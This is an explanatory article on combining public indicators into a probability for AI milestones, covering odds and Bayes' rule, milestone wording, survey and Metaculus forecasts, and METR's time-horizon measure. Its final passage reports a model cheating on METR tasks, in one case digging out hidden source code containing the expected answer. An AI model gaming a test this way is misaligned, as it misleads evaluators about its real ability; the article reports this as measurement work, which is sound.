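# Combining many public indicators into one probability for an AI milestone (mosaic forecasting)

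## What a mosaic forecast is and the probability it rests on

A mosaic forecast is a single probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, estimated from many different kinds of public evidence. In AI forecasting, the event is usually a milestone in capability or economic impact, such as an AI system that can do most paid work. The evidence may include test scores, computing power, company accounts, employment data and other people's forecasts. No single piece of evidence settles the question, and most of it was collected for other purposes.

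Take someone who, in early 2026, has to say how probable it is that machines will outperform humans at every task by the end of 2028. She has four things on her desk. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has risen from about 8% to 37%. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among the companies putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. A study of the Danish labour market has found hardly any effect of language models on the wider economy through early 2024. And the AI researchers who answered a survey in 2023 gave the milestone, at the median, an even chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey the year before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report all four in a review for the American research organisation RAND. (Language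 models drafted most of the review's text, and its authors checked it.)

There is no obvious way to add up these pieces, which are measured in shares of questions, dollars, jobs and calendar years. The test score and the spending look like reasons to expect the milestone soon. The Danish result looks like a reason to doubt it, though it is old, and a technology can spread for years before it shows in national statistics. She cannot tell from the survey's median of 2047 how much of the probability falls before 2029. The survey also overlaps with the rest of her evidence, since the researchers had seen the test scores of their day. Anyone who turns all this into 3% or 15% has judged how much each piece should count, and the arithmetic below is mainly a way to write those judgements down so that other people can check them.

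### Where the name comes from

The word "mosaic" comes from investment analysis. CFA Institute's *Standard II(A) Material Nonpublic Information* (2024), part of a professional code for financial analysts, forbids them to act on "material" nonpublic facts, meaning those that would probably move the price of a security. Under what it calls mosaic theory, however, an analyst may combine public facts with minor nonpublic ones and act on the conclusion, even if that conclusion would have been inside information had the company told her. In one of its examples, an analyst reads the accounts of several furniture makers, visits their operations and asks designers and retailers which styles are selling. He concludes that one company's earnings will drop sharply next quarter and recommends selling its stock.

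American courts used the mosaic image before the analysts' code took its present form. The law firm Tucker Ellis traces the idea to federal appeals courts from the 1970s onward, and cites the opinion in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers*, which describes a skilled analyst piecing "seemingly inconsequential data" together with public information. The SEC, the American securities regulator, took the same position in 2000, when it adopted a rule against companies tipping off selected investors. A company may give an analyst an immaterial detail even if that detail completes a mosaic that is material as a whole, but it may not split a material fact into pieces that seem harmless and disclose them separately.

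This doctrine governs which facts an analyst may use. It doesn't cover how much each fact should count, which is the hard part for a forecaster. But forecasters can use one piece of its advice, the CFA Institute's instruction to save and document all research. Analysts keep these records to defend themselves against accusations of insider trading, but without them nobody, including the forecaster, could later find out why a forecast was 15% and not 5%.

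In AI forecasting, "mosaic" is a loose label rather than the name of an established method. Sarma and colleagues use "triangulation" across several imperfect signals to mean much the same thing. The practice is older than the label. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who wrote a widely read series on the subject, drew on a number of technical reports to estimate the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). He put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A later critique, *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, counted nine in-depth pieces behind his summary and found that only three seemed to contain a quantitative forecast of the year. If so, the other six could affect his estimates only through his judgement of what they implied.

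### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Write M for "the milestone comes in time" and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of M after E as P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E), where P(E | M) stands for the probability of seeing E if M is true. The rule gives the probability of not-M in the same way, with the same P(E) underneath. Divide one by the other and P(E) drops out:

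odds of M after E = odds of M before E × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the milestone will come in time divided by its probability if the milestone will not. In an invented example, a forecaster starts at 20% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability from 20% to 33%.

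Counting cases shows why this works. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that all look like ours today, the milestone comes in time in 200. The evidence turns up in 60% of those 200 worlds (120) and in 30% of the other 800 (240). Someone who sees the evidence is therefore in one of 360 worlds, and the milestone comes in time in 120 of them, or 33%. The two percentages affect this result only through their ratio, 60 to 30. Evidence that is almost certain to turn up whether or not the milestone comes in time has a ratio close to 1 and should move the forecast very little, however striking it looks.

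Many forecasters work with log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. The table shows the effect of a likelihood ratio of 2 on four invented starting points.

| Probability before | Odds before | Log odds before | Odds after | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.04 | −3.20 | 3.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 33% |
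| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 18 | 2.89 | 95% |

The log odds rise by 0.69 in every row, but the probability rises by 2, 13, 17 and 5 percentage points. So how many percentage points a piece of news moves a forecast depends on the forecaster's probability before the news.

The rule also works in reverse, because any change of forecast implies a likelihood ratio, even if the forecaster didn't have one in mind. Asterisk magazine's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a question on INFER, a forecasting platform that the American government uses, about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. Early that year the ruling junta posted new election rules and announced tests of voting machines, and some forecasters raised their probabilities, for example from 22% to 45%. That change moves the odds from 0.28 to 0.82, a ratio of about 2.9, which treats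 the news as almost three times as probable if an election was coming that year as if it was not. But a junta that planned a later election, or wanted to look as if it planned one, might well have done the same things, and the article presents the episode as a collective overcorrection.

Odds can also measure how much forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In 2025 the panel considered whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another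 quarter gave 30%. The corresponding odds, 4.3 and 0.43, differ by a factor of ten, even though all the experts could read the same public evidence.

The likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is given, knowing one reveals nothing more about another. Two indicators can rise together and still meet this condition if the approach of the milestone is the only thing that links them. In the opening case, spending and test scores have another link, because spending pays for the computers that train the models that set the test records. Even if the milestone does not come by 2028, high spending is a reason to expect high scores. If each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 2 (again an invented figure), multiplying the ratios raises the probability from 20% to 50%. But if the test score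 adds nothing once the spending is known, the correct probability is still 33%.

The same doubt applies to agreement among forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But elsewhere in the review they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This considerably weakens the claim that the methods are independent.

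### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability for one event is hard to call right or wrong, so people usually evaluate many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

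In an invented example, a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that do not. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.163. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the forecaster had given the third event 99% instead of 60%, its squared difference would have been 0.98 and the mean would have risen to 0.37.

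Good calibration is not enough by itself. A second forecaster who gives one-third to each of the same three events, of which exactly one happens, matches the frequency perfectly and scores 0.222, which is worse than 0.163, because she never separated the event that happened from the two that did not. (Three forecasts are of course far too few to judge anybody's calibration. They only show the sum.)

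### Three ways of combining evidence

*Updating odds* begins with a base rate, the probability held before considering the indicators, and multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. A forecaster might start from researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in most fields) by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* explains his calculation.

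*Building an index* means putting several measurements on one scale and averaging them. The forecaster must then translate the average into a probability. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) praises a related method in *Future Indices*, a report from the American think tank CSET. That method uses a few overlapping questions, which together capture a vague concept better than any one of them could.

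*Mixing models* means taking a weighted average of the probabilities that each model produces on its own. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with published timelines, and described its weights as a rough approximation of how its team saw the "relative trustworthiness" of each.

The choice of method affects how a forecaster uses the four items. Someone who updates odds has to assign a likelihood ratio to each, including the Danish study. An index can easily include the test score and the spending, but it has no natural place for a survey that already contains a date. Someone who mixes models treats the survey as one of the forecasts to average, after working out what its answers imply for 2028, and uses the test score only if one of the models does.

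### Why AI milestones are hard cases

Weather forecasters issue thousands of forecasts and soon see how each one turned out. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, and Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved forecasts of it to score. This is a problem for all three methods. Nobody can count how often a spending boom came before a milestone and how often it came before a disappointment, so the likelihood ratio has to be a judgement. Forecasters also can't use past results to match index levels to probabilities or to decide which model deserves more weight. They can instead look at track records on shorter and clearer questions, where the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, has shown strong calibration, but that skill may not transfer to AGI. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially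 about AI after months of structured debate.

People also disagree about what the event is. In the 2023 survey, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The RAND review defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is surely a lower bar. Changing the definition changes the likelihood ratios as well as the date. For example, the Danish study is some evidence about the automation of jobs but rather little about what a system can do inside a laboratory. Differing definitions are also a problem for mixtures, and Epoch AI cautions that its models forecast slightly different things. Precise definitions would help, but *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool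 for making sense of AI progress* notes that they take a lot of work to write, and that bundles of overlapping questions take even more and do not solve the problem completely.

Measures can also become less informative over time. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, only a few points apart. Sarma and colleagues also cite work in which GPT-4 could guess missing answer options from the test 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. A jump on MMLU could reasonably have changed a forecast in 2021, but another point today would be about as probable if the milestone were close as if it were decades away, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. An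 index that still included MMLU would hardly move, even if the models were improving fast.

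## Writing down the milestone so that it can be judged

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which two wordings of a similar milestone produced median dates 69 years apart. The survey asked 1,714 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median date was 2047. It asked 774 about the "full automation of labor", the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The median date for that was 2116. The survey told both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. By comparison,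 the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in the year before the survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

If the definitions are read literally, high-level machine intelligence and full automation should arrive at about the same time. A machine that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the gap between the two forecasts has been more than sixty years in every survey, not just in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

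Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought more about physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. The last mistake is easy to make, since Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", a reading that the survey's instructions ruled out.

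The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 34 years in the first format and after 17 in the second. The survey's date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Anyone who uses that date in a mosaic forecast also has to adopt the survey's definition and its assumption about science.

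### Two Metaculus questions

Forecasting platforms have to declare an answer eventually, so they use narrower definitions. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a date that has since drawn about 1,800 forecasters. An early version had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and conceded that it set a somewhat lower bar than some other definitions. In that version a single system has to do four things:

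- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
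- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. This excludes a bundle of specialised programs.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try to expose the machine, and participants can exchange images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car and average 90% on a large set of questions. An earlier wording, preserved in a copy on the prediction market Manifold, also required at least 75% in every subject and 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems. Because the criteria can change while a question is open, two forecast dates from the same page are comparable only if the criteria stayed the same.

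The table gives the community's median dates from saved copies of the pages. One copy comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI.

| Copy of the page | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, around early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
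| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. Both dates then moved earlier, by more than nine months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for general AI. These shifts do not necessarily all reflect a change of mind about AI. In August 2025, forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026, and when that day passed without a ruling, that probability had to move to later dates.

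In the latest copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, which had already passed while the question was still open. Some of this is probably due to old forecasts that nobody updated. But some forecasters may have chosen past dates deliberately, because under the early version's rules the date that counts is when the system's capabilities first became public, even if the judges rule on them much later.

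The criteria also depend on things that have little to do with ability. Outsiders usually can't check how many SAT exams were in a system's training data, and a company has no commercial reason to test its best model on a 1980s video game. In another prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader explained a bet on "no" by citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That is a sensible way to bet on the question, but a forecaster would be wrong to treat the resulting price as evidence about general ability.

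Sarma and colleagues argue that criteria clear enough to resolve are necessarily narrower than most ideas of AGI, and that this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. I expect this to be true of the four tests above, but not always, because a narrow criterion such as the model car could delay the date for years after all the others are met.

### A milestone inside a company

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calls its main milestone "Automated Coder" and avoids the word AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than write code without AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) applied the same test to "an AGI company", which need not be the leading one.

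The definition fits the purpose well, since it compares the value of the AI with the value of the people. But no company has to choose between them, so there is no event for a judge to look up. A company could pass the threshold and keep all its engineers, for instance to decide what to build, or it could dismiss half of them to save money long before reaching the threshold.

Outsiders have to rely on proxies such as coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues cite widely different estimates of it. A study by the evaluator METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but staff may misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, which Sarma and colleagues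 describe, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own median estimate of current uplift is 2, puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of about 20 and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. If current uplift is 1.04, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months. If current uplift is 4, reaching 20 takes fewer than three doublings, or 13 months. The disagreement about current uplift therefore shifts the forecast by two and a half years, even with the same threshold and growth rate.

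### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The survey date of 2047 assumed that science would continue undisturbed, which makes it a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if some stated condition C is true. Turning it into an unconditional one takes two more numbers, the probability of the condition and the probability of the milestone M without it:

P(M) = P(M | C) × P(C) + P(M | not C) × P(not C)

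The condition can also be the milestone itself. In April and May 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, LEAP for short, answered a two-part question about AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article has a different bar, top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.)

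The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The second part of the question assumes that the panel eventually agrees, so its median of 2050 shouldn't be reported as the date by which experts expect AGI. Multiplying the conditional probability by 0.8, the probability that the panel ever agrees, gives a rough unconditional probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, with 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). A straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

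These figures are rough because medians cannot strictly be multiplied. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The median is 80% in the first column of percentages and 50% in the second, as in the real panel, and the product of these medians is 40%. But the median of the experts' individual probabilities for 2050 is only 20%, and with other invented answers it could be above 40%. The right method is to multiply each panellist's two answers and then take the median of the products, which requires the individual responses.

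Even then, the result is the probability that experts will vote that AGI exists. An expert who is sure that AGI will exist by 2050, but expects her colleagues to still be arguing about it, should give a lower probability than she would for AGI existing by then.

The AI Futures forecasts have a different kind of condition. Lifland and colleagues give median dates for the Automated Coder that range from late 2027 to early 2030, conditional on "going as fast as is technically feasible". The condition would not hold if a government or company chose to slow down.

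Suppose one forecaster publishes a 60% probability that a milestone will be reached by the end of 2029 if nobody slows progress down. She thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown, in which case she would give the milestone 20%, so her unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 40%. A second forecaster publishes an unconditional 30%. The published figures average 45%, but the two unconditional probabilities average 35%. The ten-point error comes from treating the first forecast as unconditional, and adding more forecasters like the first would make it larger. Someone who wants to pool such forecasts has to estimate the missing numbers and publish them, or ask everyone for a forecast under the same condition.

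### Turning a vague milestone into a judgeable one

A forecaster might start with the statement "AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by the end of 2028". The thresholds in this example are invented. She first has to decide which stage of the technology she means. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. She chooses capability, but only in systems that customers can buy, because she can't observe systems that aren't for sale.

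Next she replaces "do the job" with something that leaves a public record, here the results of an independent test on long software tasks. Such a substitution can stray too far from the original milestone. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* was easy to judge, and resolved "no", but it was about company announcements rather than AI capability.

The forecaster then names a judge. The market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 relied on agreement among "industry experts", and a trader objected that such experts are biased and asked for a scientific test instead. Without named experts or a voting rule, nobody could say whether the experts had agreed. The early version of the Metaculus question is better because the author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute by majority vote.

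She also needs one deadline for the system's release and a later one for the proof that it qualifies. Otherwise, a model released in December 2028 would miss the milestone merely because testing takes time.

Finally, the test may break. Its answers may leak into training data, its scoring may turn out to be faulty, or its owner may stop running it. If a missing test counts as "no", the forecast is partly about whether someone will pay for one. If a missing test cancels the question, the forecast becomes conditional on the test taking place, and evaluators are more likely to pay for a hard test when models look close to passing it. A third option is to fall back on people. Some draft questions in *Long list of AI questions* resolve by the best estimate of a "resolution council". This costs some objectivity but keeps the forecast unconditional, and she adopts it:

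> The milestone is reached if a single AI system, on sale to businesses by 31 December 2028, completes at least 80 of 100 software tasks without human help. Experienced engineers must have needed at least 40 hours for each task, and the tasks must have been secret until the test. An organisation with no financial tie to the developer must publish the result by 30 June 2029. Three judges, named in advance, settle disputes by majority vote. If no valid result exists by the June deadline, the judges vote on whether any system on sale by the end of 2028 would have passed.

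Before estimating a probability, the forecaster tests the milestone's wording on awkward cases. Suppose a company announces that AI writes 90% of its code. That doesn't count, and she agrees that it shouldn't. Suppose a laboratory has a system that would pass but uses it only internally. That doesn't count either, so if she is worried about internal use, she has chosen the wrong milestone. Finally, suppose a system completes 83 tasks, but an engineer restarted it after a crash on six of them. If a restart counts as help, the score is 77 and the system fails. The wording is unclear on this, so she adds that an engineer may restart the system if they give it no new information.

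Real cases are useful for the same purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports on a five-minute Turing test with the language model GPT-4.5. That is too short for Metaculus's question on general AI, which specifies two hours. For Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, a judge would have to work out what kind of test "would win the Loebner Silver Prize".

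### The objection from uneven abilities

Some AI researchers think AGI cannot work as a milestone, however carefully it is worded, because there is no single threshold to define. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument. AI abilities are uneven, so a system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. If abilities stay uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine measures of different abilities.

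The RAND paper responds that a definition covering *all* tasks at the level of a human expert is still coherent, and that a system with uneven abilities hasn't met it yet. It concedes that progress is hard to interpret, since a system that beats humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. One attempt to measure general ability, which the paper cites, gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57% across ten cognitive domains, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. A forecaster can't estimate a date from those two scores without knowing how hard the deficits are to fix.

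The reply succeeds for the definition it covers, but RAND's own main definition requires systems that can perform "most economically valuable work". The unevenness matters again with "most", because someone has to decide which work to count and how to weight it, and two reasonable lists could lead to different judgments of the same system. LEAP's definition deals with this by fixing the shares at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. However, the hardest occupation then determines the date, and evidence about the easier ones is of little help in predicting it.

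## Choosing the indicators and grading them

After writing down the milestone, the forecaster has to choose her evidence. She can sort public measurements of AI by their place in the chain of causes that leads to the milestone. Inputs are the money companies spend on chips and researchers. Capabilities are what the resulting models can do, as shown in tests. Effects include customers' use of the models and the changes in revenue and employment that follow. She can also use people's opinions about where AI is heading, which appear in surveys, market prices and company statements.

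Inputs give the earliest warning, but a lot can go wrong between buying the chips and reaching the milestone. Effects arrive late and have many other causes, although they are closer to what most people care about. The most useful kind depends on the milestone. Scores on long software tasks are close to the software milestone worded earlier. Employment figures are further from it, because the milestone could come before employers react. For a forecast about the automation of office work, employment figures are the closer indicator.

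Opinions have no fixed place in the chain, because forecasters read the test scores and their forecasts can in turn affect spending. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as a precedent. It began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to meet.

The table gives one recent figure of each kind. The time horizon comes from METR, which publishes its measurements on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values as of October 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) calculates the employment gap from the records of ADP, an American payroll company.

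| Kind | Recent figure | Published by | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Leading training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion (early 2026) | Sarma and colleagues, for RAND | Months, since outsiders often have to estimate the cost | Computing power is necessary for capability but doesn't guarantee it |
| Capabilities | Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success | METR | At least one to two weeks per model, often longer | Covers tidy software tasks, and METR skips some models |
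| Effects | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs is 19% short of their peers' (June 2026) | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | About six weeks | Other causes could produce the same gap |
| Opinions | Median date of November 2030 for the first general AI (October 2026) | Metaculus | Very short, but old forecasts stay in the median | Forecasters read the same public evidence |

### A test of an indicator's worth

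The forecaster grades an indicator by asking how much more probable a given reading is if the milestone will come in time than if it will not. This is the likelihood ratio again, and she should estimate it before she sees the reading, so that the result doesn't bias her. The next table applies the test to two possible readings at the end of 2027. All the probabilities are invented, and she starts with a 20% probability that the milestone will come in time.

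| Reading | Probability if the milestone will come | Probability if it will not | Forecast if the reading appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system on sale completes half of a secret set of 20-hour software tasks | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Spending on data centres is still growing | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |

The software test is the strong indicator. She expects a 40% chance that it will raise her forecast by 20 points and a 60% chance that it will lower it by about 13, an average move of 16 points. The spending figure will move her forecast by about 3 points on average, because she expects growth in either case. But an end to the boom would cut her forecast from 20% to 8%, so she should keep watching the figure without raising her forecast at every new record.

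This test can show how much faulty measurement weakens an indicator. Suppose a loophole in the software tasks means that a system could reach the same score without the ability in 60% of the worlds where the milestone does not come, rather than 30%. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.3, and a good result now raises her probability only from 20% to 25%.

### RAND's ratings

Sarma and colleagues grade six common signals in their review for RAND.

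| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and the participants are not representative |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Could break if training methods or tests change |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
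| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

(Scaling laws are the regular improvements in model performance that researchers have observed as computing power and data grow.)

According to a note under RAND's table, the ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". A forecaster who misses the note could mistake "high" for a large likelihood ratio. Investment deserves its top rating as evidence that companies are really spending the money, but in the invented example above, continued spending moved the forecast by only two points. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is harder to defend, even by RAND's own criteria, given the shared networks and incentives mentioned earlier.

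The low rating for economic impact applies to forecasts of growth and employment. It shouldn't put anyone off using measured employment.

This table omits test results because RAND lists them separately, under headings such as novel reasoning and the automation of AI research. Their status goes out of date quickly. In early 2026, the review placed the best models well below human experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in the next test in the series.

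The review's summary recommends concrete triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI systems that finish multi-week software projects on their own. But a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because people tend to dispute what a threshold means once a system has crossed it. A forecaster can follow both pieces of advice by deciding in advance when she will reconsider her forecast, then checking how the result came about before deciding how much to change it.

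### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted capability indicator, and it is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, expressed as the time they take a human expert. A system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it can do.

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. It then runs the AI system on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

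probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 0.5. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 0.8.

The example milestone requires 80% success on tasks of at least 40 hours, so only the 80% horizon matches it, and only if the tasks in the test are like METR's. According to Metavert, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but models released since 2024 have improved faster, and recent estimates are closer to four months. At the four-month rate, the 50% horizon would reach 40 hours in seven months, while the 80% horizon would take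 about 20 months.

METR's tasks may not be representative of real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR chooses ones that a computer can score and that need no background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might finish it sooner. When METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, the AI systems did substantially worse. Results also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 system with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

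*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that would shift a forecast date by only about five months.

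Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the time horizon through that range is therefore weaker evidence about later progress than it looks.

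METR's suite has few tasks at the top of the scale. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, only 31 took 8 hours or longer, and METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The trouble became obvious when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it dug out hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

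- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

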